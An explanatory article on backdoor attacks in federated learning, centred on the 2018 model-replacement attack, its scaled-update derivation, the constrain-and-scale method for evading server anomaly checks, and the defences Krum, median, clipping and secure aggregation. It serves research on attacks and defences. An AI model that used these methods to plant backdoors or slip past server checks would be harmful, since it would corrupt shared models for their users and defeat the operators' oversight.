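# Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning under IID Data: The Early Attack Families and What They Assume about the Attacker

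## Federated averaging, backdoors and IID data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, such as phone users or hospitals with patient scans. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server, which merges the copies into one. Google researchers proposed the method in 2016, with next-word prediction on phone keyboards as a leading use. Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on or whether the client trained honestly.

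A backdoor attack exploits this blind spot. One or more malicious clients change the shared model so that it behaves normally on almost every input but gives the attacker's chosen answer on a few. Researchers have published such attacks, and defences against them, since 2018, and much of the dispute depends on how similar the honest clients' data are. The simplest assumption is that every client holds a random sample from the same pool, so the data are independent and identically distributed (IID). People often describe the early attacks as IID work, although several of the papers gave their clients dissimilar data.

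### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). The server holds the global model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round, the server picks a new random set of clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains its copy for a few passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors on that data, and returns the result. The server averages the returned models to produce the global model for the next round.

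Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the rule as

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

Here G is the global model at the start of the round and G′ is the global model at the end. L_i is client i's model after local training, so L_i − G is that client's update. The sum Σ runs over the m clients that the server selected. The total number of clients is n, and η (eta) is the global learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves. If η equals n/m, the factor η/n becomes 1/m and G′ is the plain average of the m returned models. A smaller η moves the global model only part of the way toward that average.

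The settings in that paper show the difference. For image classification, it used n = 100 clients, m = 10 per round and η = 1, so each update had a weight of 1/100 and the global model moved a tenth of the way towards the average. For next-word prediction, it used about 80,000 clients, 100 per round and η = 800. Each update again had a weight of about 1/100, but with 100 updates per round the global model moved approximately all the way to the average.

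McMahan and colleagues also weight each client by the number of examples it holds, which the formula above leaves out. The server usually has to rely on the client to report this number, and a malicious client can raise its influence by overstating it, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*.

Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit recognisers, training the two members of each pair on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore starts every round from a common model, so any client the server selects, honest or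 not, receives a complete copy of the current global model.

### Backdoors in centrally trained models

Backdoors in neural networks were studied before they were used against federated learning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer wants the network to pass this test but to answer differently from an honestly trained network on inputs that contain a secret feature, called the trigger.

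They took ordinary training images, added the trigger to copies of some of them, changed the labels on those copies and trained on the mixture. For handwritten digits, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the corner. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also put a backdoor into a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Finally, they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

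Later work judges a backdoor by two measures that correspond to the trainer's two goals. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs to which the model gives the attacker's answer. If that answer is "bird" and a tenth of the test images show birds, even a clean model will have an attack success rate of about 10%. Federated learning adds a concern that the customer in *BadNets* did not have, because honest clients go on training the model after the attacker has finished. Persistence, which is how long the backdoor keeps working after the last malicious update, therefore matters too.

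Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish pixel patterns that the attacker adds to an image, as in *BadNets*, from semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as a car being green. With a semantic backdoor, the attacker does not have to alter the input when the model is in use, because anyone's photograph of a green car will trigger it.

### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and dilution

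The trainer in *BadNets* controlled the whole training set and procedure, whereas a malicious client in federated learning controls only one of many copies of the model. In data poisoning, the client changes only its training data. In model poisoning, it also changes the training procedure or edits its update before sending it. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. Black-box attackers can change only their local data, white-box attackers can also adjust the settings of local training, and full-box attackers can replace the local training program.

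Not all poisoning is a backdoor. In label flipping, for example, the attacker relabels cars as planes and the model starts to get ordinary cars wrong. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on clothing images in which 4% malicious clients cut the model's recall on the targeted class, the share of that class's images the model recognises, by 10%. A routine test reveals this kind of damage but does not reveal a good backdoor.

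Averaging makes life hard for a client that only poisons its data, and a small calculation shows why. Consider a single parameter that now stands at 0, and suppose that the backdoor works once the parameter reaches 0.5. Ten clients take part and the server takes the full average. Nine of them are honest, and their updates run from 0.00 to 0.04 in steps of 0.005, with a mean of 0.02. The tenth has trained on poisoned data and its update is 1.00, well past the threshold. The new value is

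(9 × 0.02 + 1.00) / 10 = 0.118

The malicious client's own model has the backdoor, but the global model does not. With the weight of 1/100 from the image experiments above, the parameter would move by only 0.0118, and honest clients may gradually undo that change in later rounds.

The calculation is only an illustration, because a real network has millions of parameters and its behaviour does not change in proportion to any one of them. Experimental results are consistent with it, though. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the *BadNets* recipe in federated learning as a baseline, with "bird" as the target class, the attack success rate stayed at 10%, the floor for ten equally common classes.

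Dilution protects the model only while the attacker sends updates of ordinary size. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one client that knows the other updates can make the sum equal any vector it likes. The best-known attack of 2018 exploits this weakness by scaling up the malicious update before sending it.

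### IID clients and unlike clients

McMahan and colleagues define the IID case by comparing f(w), the average error of a model w over all clients' data, with F_k(w), its average error over the data of client k alone. If the examples are distributed to clients uniformly at random, the expected value of F_k(w) equals f(w). Each client then faces the same learning problem as the whole federation, apart from chance variation in its sample. In the non-IID case, F_k may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of f. They expected real federated data to be non-IID from the start, since the data on a phone depends on who uses it. Clients may also hold different amounts of data, whether or not the data are IID.

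Most experiments start from a public dataset with no natural owners, so researchers have to divide it among simulated clients. For their IID split, McMahan and colleagues shuffled 60,000 digit images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For a heterogeneous split, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. Training was much slower on this second split, which they called "pathological". In one setting, the global model took 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID split and 173 on the pathological one.

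A Dirichlet split gives finer control. Each random draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of class shares that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew one such list for each of 100 clients and used it to choose that client's 500 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The concentration parameter α sets how uneven the shares are, from a single class per client as α approaches zero to the same mix for every client as α approaches infinity. Plain FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy in their most skewed settings, against 86.0% for central training. Adding momentum at the server, which carries part of each round's change into the next, raised the 30.1% to 76.9%.

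Papers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues spread it over the classes, so with ten equally common classes, α = 0.5 puts a weight of 0.05 on each. Others give every class the full value, so the same number describes a much milder skew. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026), a medical-imaging study that uses α = 0.5, defines it this second way. The table shows the difference for a client with 500 images from a ten-class dataset, where an even mix would be 50 per class. The last column is the standard deviation of the count for any one class.

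| How the images are dealt out | What one client tends to hold | Spread around 50 per class |
|---|---|---|
| IID | close to 50 of every class | 7 |
| Dirichlet, 0.9 on each class | most classes, in uneven amounts | 47 |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 on each class | a few classes well ahead of the rest | 61 |
| Two classes per client | 250 of each of two classes | 100 |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 shared among the classes | mostly one or two classes | 122 |
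| One class per client | 500 of a single class | 150 |

The third approach is to use data that is already divided by owner. McMahan and colleagues treated each of 1,146 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays as a client, and in a larger test each of more than 500,000 authors on a social network. *LEAF* (2018), a collection of datasets that Caldas and colleagues assembled for this purpose, includes handwritten characters from 3,550 writers and short messages from 660,120 users, who average fewer than three messages each. Real owners differ in ways that a Dirichlet split does not reproduce. With handwritten digits, for example, a Dirichlet split varies how many examples of each digit a client has, while splitting by writer also varies how the digits are written.

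Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the first well-known backdoor attack on images divided among clients by a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.9 and on text from real Reddit users, so neither experiment used IID clients. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) used digits from 3,383 real writers in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*

### What IID data give to each side

Under IID data, the honest clients in a round start from the same model and estimate the same direction of improvement. Their estimates differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples a client holds, so a client with 500 images gives an estimate about ten times as precise as a client with five. Honest updates therefore cluster together, and the server has reason to suspect an update far from the cluster. When clients hold different classes or have different handwriting, an honest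 update can also be far from the others.

Heterogeneous data can even make similarity between updates, rather than difference, a sign of attack. FoolsGold, a defence that Xie and colleagues describe, is based on the premise that honest clients with unlike data send diverse updates while malicious clients with a common goal send similar ones. It therefore gives less weight to updates that are too similar. This would make little sense if all honest clients had the same kind of data, because their updates would tend to be similar too.

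IID data help the attacker as well. A malicious client's data are then a fair sample of the whole, so it can learn from them roughly what the other clients have, and it can train honestly on them to see what an honest update looks like. Xie and colleagues describe a label-flipping attack that depends on this. The attacker looks for the class most similar to the victim class according to the model, since that confusion is the easiest to train into the model, and it can measure the similarity on its own images. When the data are heterogeneous, those images no longer represent the whole, so the attack needed a different measure, the size of the update that each candidate label would cause.

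### Server rules that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Much of the theory comes from work on Byzantine failures, in which machines may send anything, by accident or on purpose.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single update. If n clients report and up to f of them are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. With ten clients and one attacker, the server uses the seven nearest neighbours. If it counted all distances, two colluding clients could defeat the rule. One would send a vector far away to shift the group's centre, and the other would send a vector at the new centre. MultiKrum averages several updates with small totals instead of keeping one.

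In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the same fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest.

In the ten-client example, with nine updates from 0.00 to 0.04 and one of 1.00, the plain average is 0.118. The median and a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end are both 0.0225, and Krum picks a value from the middle of the honest group. If the tenth client were instead honest and the only one with pictures of trucks, its update of 1.00 would be exactly what the model needs to recognise them. All three rules would still give the same results, and the model would learn almost nothing about trucks.

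The proofs behind these rules do not cover that case. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that the honest clients' vectors are IID. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) proved in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* that a related method can withstand almost half of the machines being malicious. Their server averages the gradients (the directions of improvement that the machines report) in batches, then takes the geometric median of those averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. They too assumed IID samples, spread evenly over the machines, and left uneven data to future work. Yin and colleagues made the same assumption a year later. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that such assumptions are "explicitly false for federated learning".

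Even with IID data, the guarantees are limited. Krum's theorem requires the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient to be small relative to the true gradient's length. With ten clients, one of them an attacker, the true gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as that distance. As training nears its end, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the sampling noise remains, so the condition eventually fails however alike the clients are. The theorems also guarantee convergence, but a model can converge to high main-task accuracy and still contain a backdoor. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, years after practitioners had come to prefer it to Krum.

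Norm clipping is a simpler defense that limits the norm, or overall length, of each update. The server shrinks any update longer than a limit M to length M, keeping its direction, and then averages as usual. With M = 0.05 in the example, the malicious 1.00 becomes 0.05 and the average is 0.023. Sun and colleagues wrote clipping as division of each update by max(1, norm/M), which leaves short updates unchanged. Clipping does not compare updates with one another, so it relies less on IID data than Krum or the median, although a limit set too low will also shrink updates from honest clients with unusual data.

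Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy but interferes with most of these defences. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise to the server, but the masks cancel in the total, so the server learns the sum and nothing more about any one client. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean cannot run on a sum because they require individual updates. Clipping requires each client to prove that its hidden update is short enough, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described making such proofs efficient as an open research problem. The protocol protects clients from a server that tries to learn their individual updates, but it assumes that the clients themselves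 follow the rules.

### Six questions about any attack

Two papers can both report a backdoor that works nearly every time and still describe very different threats, mainly because they make different assumptions about what the attacker starts with. Six questions cover these assumptions.

1. How many clients does the attacker control? Percentages can mislead here. One percent of a simulated federation of 100 is one client. Sun and colleagues put a realistic phone deployment at ten million clients or more, where one percent is 100,000 compromised phones.

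2. Are those clients sure to be selected? If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, a single malicious client takes part in one round in ten on average. Some experiments use forced participation, with a malicious client in every round or on a fixed schedule. Xie and colleagues note that honest updates can quickly erase a data-poisoning attack when the server stops selecting malicious clients.

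3. What does the attacker know about the server? It may or may not know the aggregation rule, the learning rate η or a clipping limit. Sun and colleagues deliberately assumed that it knows M, so as to test their defence against a strong opponent.

4. What does it know about the other clients? In the Byzantine theory of Chen and colleagues, malicious machines know everything, down to all the data in the system and the server's random choices. A compromised phone knows the global model it has just received and whatever is stored on the phone.

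5. What data does it hold? Besides a sample for the main task, the attacker needs examples with the trigger, and it matters whether anyone else has them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their image data so that only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same kind, which work against the backdoor each time those clients train.

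6. When in training does it act? An attacker may get a single round (a single-shot attack) or many (a continuous one), and it may strike while the model is still changing fast or after it has nearly settled. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found their attack more effective close to convergence, when the honest updates largely cancel one another out.

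## 2018: replacing the global model with one scaled update

Averaging dilutes a poisoned update because the server multiplies it by a small weight before adding it to the global model. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 attack, the malicious client multiplies its update by a large number before sending it. They called this model replacement because, with the right number, the next global model is almost exactly the one the attacker trained. Sun and colleagues based their own attack tests on it in 2019, and *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a paper on backdoors in rare inputs, includes it among its attack strategies.

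### The attacker and the semantic backdoor

The attacker controls one or a few clients, for instance phones with malware in their training software. It chooses the data those clients train on, changes their local training settings, edits the finished model before sending it, and can change its behavior between rounds. It does not control the server's averaging, any checks on incoming updates, or the honest clients, who all train correctly on their own data. It wants a global model that does well on both the main task and the backdoor and keeps the backdoor for many rounds. If the server can see individual updates, the attacker also wants its own to look ordinary.

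Most of the experiments use semantic backdoors. With images, the attacker might want the model to classify every car with a racing stripe as a bird. With a phone keyboard, the attacker picks the opening of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next. One of the ten test sentences was "pasta from Astoria is", with "delicious" as the attacker's word, so the motive could be advertising.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard pixel patterns as a weaker kind of backdoor because the attacker has to interfere twice, once during training and again when someone uses the model. An attacker who can alter the input then could skip the training attack and use an adversarial example, an input with small changes computed to make an honestly trained model err. The comparison is a little unfair to pixel patterns, since computing adversarial changes usually requires some knowledge of the model, whereas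 one fixed pattern works on any image. With a semantic backdoor, the attacker can only affect inputs that happen to contain the feature.

### Deriving the scaled update

Let X be the model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and let L̃ be the model it sends. The averaging rule for the round, with the attacker's term written separately, is

G′ = G + (η/n)(L̃ − G) + (η/n) Σ_h (L_i − G)

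where Σ_h runs over the m − 1 honest clients in the round. Setting G′ equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives

L̃ − G = (n/η)(X − G) − Σ_h (L_i − G)

The attacker has G, because the server sent it, and it has trained X itself. It cannot see the honest updates, which other clients are computing at the same time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues get past this by assuming that, as the global model converges, the honest clients' deviations from it cancel and their sum is roughly zero. The last term then drops out:

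L̃ ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G)

The scaling factor n/η multiplies only the difference between the attacker's model and the global model. It equals 100 in both main experiments (100/1 for images and 80,000/800 for text).

Putting the approximate L̃ back into the averaging rule shows what the approximation costs:

G′ = X + (η/n) Σ_h (L_i − G)

The new global model is the attacker's model plus whatever step the honest clients would have made on their own in that round.

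The one-parameter example from the discussion of dilution makes this concrete. The parameter stands at 0, the backdoor works from 0.5 upwards, and the attacker's own model has the value 1. Nine honest clients send updates that add up to 0.18. With n = 100 and η = 1, the new value is

- without scaling: (0.18 + 1) / 100 = 0.0118
- with a scaling factor of 100: (0.18 + 100) / 100 = 1.0018
- with a scaling factor of 50: (0.18 + 50) / 100 = 0.5018

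The honest clients contribute 0.0018 each time. Scaling does not change their updates, and the global model keeps its main-task accuracy because X also performs the main task well.

Half the full factor just passes the threshold here. In the experiments on text, a factor of 100 made the next global model predict the attacker's word every time. Smaller factors also gave a high attack success rate, and factors above 100 did not break the global model's accuracy. The attacker therefore does not need exact values of n and η, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it can approach the right factor over several rounds by watching how the global model responds.

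The formula for the scaling factor depends on how the server combines updates. *Attack of the Tails* considers a server that weights clients by how many examples they hold, so the factor is the total number of examples held by the selected clients divided by the number the attacker holds. If ten clients are selected and hold equal numbers of examples, the factor is 10.

Scaling helped less in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences between clients' data affect backdoors. Factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered main-task accuracy. The paper also notes that a server can detect scaled weights as outliers.

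### When do honest updates cancel?

The derivation assumes that one term is small enough to drop, and whether it is depends on the stage of training and the clients' data. The reasoning below is based on the averaging rule and uses invented numbers.

Each honest update is the sum of a part d, common to all honest clients, and a part particular to the client. The common part is the direction in which everyone's data would move the model. With IID data, the individual part is only sampling noise, while with heterogeneous data it also reflects the client's own mix of classes or topics. When nine updates are added together, the common parts add up to 9d. The individual parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their sum is only about three times (the square root of nine) their typical size s. In the example, where the server divides by 100, the honest clients move the parameter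 by about 9d/100, give or take 3s/100, while the attacker moves it by 1.

| Honest clients' data | Stage of training | Common part d | Individual part s | Honest movement in the attack round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | early | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.045 ± 0.0006 |
| Heterogeneous | early | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.045 ± 0.009 |
| IID | near convergence | 0 | 0.02 | 0 ± 0.0006 |
| Heterogeneous | near convergence | 0 | 0.30 | 0 ± 0.009 |

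Early in training, the honest clients' updates do not cancel under either IID or non-IID data, because they point in largely the same direction. They are most similar when the data is IID. Near convergence, this shared direction disappears and the updates do cancel, leaving a smaller remainder for IID clients than for non-IID ones. For instance, a round of nine non-IID clients might by chance include none with pictures of trucks, which would make the remainder larger.

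The derivation therefore assumes that the global model has nearly converged, whether or not the data are IID. Bagdasaryan and colleagues start from the heterogeneous case, where individual models may be far from the global one but their deviations offset each other. *Attack of the Tails* justifies the same formula with a stronger assumption, that every honest client returns nearly the model it received. This is plausible for IID clients with plenty of data, but when clients' data differ, it may well be false for each client even if the deviations sum to nearly zero.

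The table also suggests that imperfect cancellation seldom ruins the attack in the round where it happens. Even if the early honest updates move the parameter 0.045 against the backdoor, it ends at 0.955. This margin depends on the global learning rate. If the server took the full average of the ten models (η = 10, so a scaling factor of 10), the same updates would move the parameter by 0.45 and leave it at 0.55, barely over the threshold.

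A backdoor inserted early is more likely to be erased in the rounds that follow. With η = 1 and ten honest clients whose updates each still push the parameter by 0.50 in the opposite direction, the parameter loses 0.05 per round and falls below the threshold after ten rounds. Near convergence, only the parts of the updates specific to each client remain. Even for the dissimilar clients in the table, these shift the parameter by about 0.01 per round in random directions, or about 0.1 over 100 rounds. This assumes that no honest client holds correctly labelled examples of the trigger.

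Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They trained the word model for 10,000 rounds and planted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor in a single round, which they varied. The global model quickly forgot backdoors from the very early rounds, and tended to keep those from after round 1,000 for a long time. They suggest that early in training the model is learning patterns common to all clients, such as frequent words, so the combined update is large and overwrites the parameters that encode the backdoor. Later updates, on their account, reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and mostly cancel. This is good evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one backdoor sentence and one federation of dissimilar users, and it does not show how long the backdoor would have lasted with IID clients.

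### Experiments on images and text

A Dirichlet split with parameter 0.9 divided the CIFAR-10 images among 100 clients, and each of 83,293 Reddit users was one text client, so neither federation was IID. *DOPA* (2025), an attack paper that also uses 100 clients with ten per round, calls 0.9 "mild non-IID" and uses 0.1 for its extreme case.

In the single-shot tests, the global model reached 100% attack success immediately after the attacker's one round. On images, the success rate later dropped and then rose again, an effect called re-poisoning. On text, backdoors lasted longer for sentences that open with rare words, because honest training seldom changes the parameters involved. One scaled update could also backdoor all ten sentences at once. The next global model predicted the attacker's word at least 90% of the time for each sentence, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage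 point. However, the combined update had a larger norm, which makes it easier to detect.

The repeated tests compared the average success of model replacement and data poisoning over 100 rounds, varying the number of clients the attacker controlled. On images, one malicious client in 100 using model replacement did as well as 20 using data poisoning. On text, eight malicious clients among 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50%. For comparison, a word model of this kind predicts the next word correctly at most about 20% of the time.

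The corresponding figure for data poisoning on text is uncertain. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give it as 400 clients in their introduction but as 2.5% of clients in their results, which would be 2,000 out of 80,000. An early version of the paper has 4,000. In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, they give no count and say only that model replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning. Depending on the figure, data poisoning needs 50, 250 or 500 times as many clients as the eight used for model replacement. The advantage of model replacement is large in each case, but its exact size is unclear.

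If the server draws 100 of the 80,000 clients at random each round, it will pick one of the eight malicious clients about once every 100 rounds. Starting from a clean model, a backdoor that never faded once inserted would have an average success rate of about 37% over those 100 rounds, because for much of that time no malicious client would have been picked yet. The higher reported rate of 50% could be due to a lucky early selection, a test that began with the backdoor already in place, or client selection that was not purely random. In any of these cases, the result depends heavily on the backdoor persisting, because malicious clients are selected so rarely.

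Each of the 80,000 phones is selected about once every 800 rounds on average, compared with once every ten for each of the 100 image clients. A phone's owner cannot choose whether it is selected early in training, when the backdoor would soon disappear from the model, or late.

Model replacement also worked for a pixel pattern in the style of *BadNets*, for which data poisoning had failed completely. But the attacker needed 20,000 clean images to train its model. With fewer, the model tended to classify almost every image as a bird. An average client holds 500 images, so the attacker in this test had as much data as 40 clients. That is a large assumption, and it comes close to assuming IID data on the attacker's side, since that many images from the common pool are a good sample of everyone's data.

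### Making the scaled update look ordinary

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two reasons why an update multiplied by 100 might go undetected, even though its size should make it stand out. Only one of these reasons depends on the clients' data.

The first is secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server whether the clients' data are IID or not.

The second reply concerns a server that can inspect updates. Here the attacker trains its model against the detector as well as for the backdoor. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker adds a second term:

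loss = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures errors on a mixture of main-task and backdoor examples. L_ano measures how unusual the model would look to the server, for example by its distance from the global model or the angle between the two. The weight α, which is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter of the same name, sets how much each term counts. In this method, called constrain-and-scale, the attacker uses the combined loss to look for a model that contains the backdoor and stays within the range the server accepts, then scales that model before sending it. A simpler variant, train-and-scale, leaves the loss unchanged and scales the finished update only up to the length the server tolerates. Both assume that the attacker knows, or can estimate, what the server checks. "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" defends this assumption on the usual security principle that a defence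 should not depend on secrecy. It also argues that hiding the length limit would protect little, because the server has to set it high enough to let most honest updates through.

An attacker with several clients can split the scaled update among them so that each sends a shorter one. In the text experiments, five malicious clients among the 100 in a round sent updates of normal length and still achieved 50% attack success.

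Checks on the direction of updates did not do much better. In the text experiments, honest updates were almost at right angles to one another, so the attacker's update did not stand out for pointing in an unrelated direction, and scaling did not change that direction. A server can detect the scaling by comparing each submitted model with the previous global model. Against that check, constrain-and-scale kept the two models similar and achieved higher attack success than train-and-scale.

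Scaling can make the attacker's submitted model less accurate on ordinary images, so a server might reject any client whose model does badly on them. To test how accurate honest clients' models are, Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 more rounds of image training after round 10,000, when the global model was already 91% accurate. Of the 100 clients, 28 submitted at least one model with an accuracy of 10%, which is what guessing would achieve. They attribute this to uneven class mixes and a high learning rate in local training, and report that more uneven mixes produced more such clients. A server that rejected these models would have excluded much of its honest data.

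This second reply therefore relies on clients having different data, even though later work calls this level of skew mild. An honest client with a balanced sample of all ten classes would be less likely to return a model that guesses, although the high learning rate might still cause some failures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not run an IID comparison to separate the effects of skew and learning rate. In an IID federation where the server can see individual updates, the attacker would probably find it much harder to avoid detection, and their evidence does not show that the attacker would succeed.

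### Krum, the median and differential privacy

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum on text with 1,000 clients in one round and found that it made the attack easier. An attacker with a tiny fraction of those clients was very likely to have its model chosen. The attacker did not need to scale its update, because Krum keeps a single update instead of averaging. It only had to submit a backdoored model close to the current global model, where the honest models are densest.

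Simple geometry explains the result. Suppose every honest update has length r and all of them are at right angles to each other, roughly as in the text experiments. The squared distance between any two is r² + r² = 2r². If a malicious update has length s and is at right angles to all the honest ones, its squared distance from each is r² + s². When s is smaller than r, the malicious update has the smallest total squared distance, so Krum selects it, even if it is the only malicious update among a thousand.

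By the same reasoning, IID data would narrow this opening but not close it. Near convergence, the updates of IID clients are mostly sampling noise, which also points in unrelated directions. But this noise shrinks as each client holds more data, so the attacker would have to fit its backdoor into a shorter update, and some backdoors might not fit.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that against MultiKrum, which averages several updates, the attacker can go back to scaling while keeping the malicious update close to the others. They concede that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but object that it lowers accuracy. With no attack, a word model trained with the median reached 16.2% accuracy, against 19.3% with ordinary averaging. They attribute the gap to the diversity of the users, whose unusual contributions the median discards. In an IID federation, the median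 and the mean of the honest updates would be close, so this objection would be much weaker.

"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" also tested two steps from differentially private training, which limits what the model can reveal about any one client. The server limits the length of each update and adds random noise to the average. With 1,000 clients per round, the attack still worked when at least 50 were malicious. It worked much better for some backdoor sentences than for others, and the updates for five of the ten sentences exceeded a length limit of 15. Noise had less effect than the length limit, and even at a noise level of 0.1 the attack succeeded 25% of the time. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

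The update length an attacker needs depends on how surprising the backdoor is. With a scaling factor of 80, teaching the model to complete the pasta sentence with "delicious" needed an update of length 53.3. The rarer word "palatable" needed 89.5, and the more common "amazing" needed 37.3. All three lengths are well above 15, which is why a length limit hurts this attack in particular. Sun and colleagues later reported that clipping stops the scaled attack when the attacker doesn't try to stay within the limit.

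Bagdasaryan and colleagues call 50 malicious clients in a round realistic because federated learning is supposed to work with untrusted devices. But a server choosing 1,000 clients at random will pick 50 malicious ones only if the attacker controls about 5% of the federation, or 4,000 of its 80,000 phones. Without a defence, eight phones were enough for the repeated attack. The comparison is rough because one test measures success after a single round and the other averages it over 100. Still, it suggests that clipping and noise greatly increased the number of phones an attacker needs, and that the defence worked better than their discussion implies.

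### Answers to the six questions

| Question | Images (CIFAR-10) | Text (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| How many clients? | 1 of 100 | 8 of about 80,000, without defences |
| Sure to be selected? | Yes in the single-shot test; about one round in ten under random selection | Yes in the single-shot test; about one round in 100 under random selection |
| Knowledge of the server | The ratio n/η, at least roughly; the detection rule, if there is one | The same, plus the length limit in the privacy tests |
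| Knowledge of other clients | None beyond the global model, but their updates must roughly cancel | The same |
| Data | Main-task images, and the only pictures with the backdoor feature; 20,000 clean images for the pixel pattern | Ordinary text and the chosen sentences |
| Timing | Best near convergence | Best near convergence; the model soon forgets early backdoors |

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call model replacement "less realistic" than repeated poisoning, and say that replacing the model without detection typically takes privileged access and precise control over the aggregation process. This overstates what the attack needs, since the attacker in the 2018 experiments never accesses the server and a rough scaling factor is enough. Their case is stronger on timing, because an ordinary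 client cannot arrange to be selected near convergence. The attack also assumes a server that averages updates without limiting their length.

Repeated poisoning also places requirements on the attacker. In Wehbi and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, up to 30% of the participating clients were malicious, or 12 of the 40 selected in each round. How often malicious clients take part also affects how defences are judged. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences in federated learning, found that recent defences can fail under realistic client participation and identified conditions in which older methods are still good enough.

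## 2018–2019: one malicious client under a stated IID assumption

A few months after Bagdasaryan and colleagues described model replacement, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, attacked federated averaging under tighter assumptions. Their attacker controls exactly one client, has no accomplices and cannot see the other clients' updates. They explicitly assume that the clients' data are IID because this makes malicious updates easier to tell from honest ones, and so makes it harder for the attacker to stay hidden.

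Their account of the attack includes another reason why IID data make it harder. The attacker wants the model to learn a wrong label while every honest client trains it on the right one. When the honest clients all hold the same kind of data, their updates push the model in the same direction.

### One sandal and no trigger

The attacker picks a few examples from the same distribution as the test data and a wrong label for each. The attacker wants the global model to give those labels but stay accurate on everything else. Most of the experiments use only one example. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing and footwear in ten classes, it is a picture of a sandal that the model should classify as a sneaker. The attacker does not alter the picture, and there is no trigger that would work on other pictures.

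This fits the broad definition of a backdoor, since the model works normally except on an input that the attacker chose. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), a paper on getting past defences in distributed learning, explicitly counts a single sample as a backdoor and gives the example of a system that mistakes one specific person for another. Still, misclassifying one chosen input is a much narrower result than misclassifying every image with a certain pixel pattern.

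With one input, an attack success rate could only be 0% or 100%, so Bhagoji and colleagues report the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to the attacker's label. A confidence of 0.9 on one sandal cannot be compared with a 90% success rate over thousands of triggered images. Main-task accuracy is also a poor measure of side effects. Sandals make up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying one in twenty of the other sandals as sneakers would lower overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

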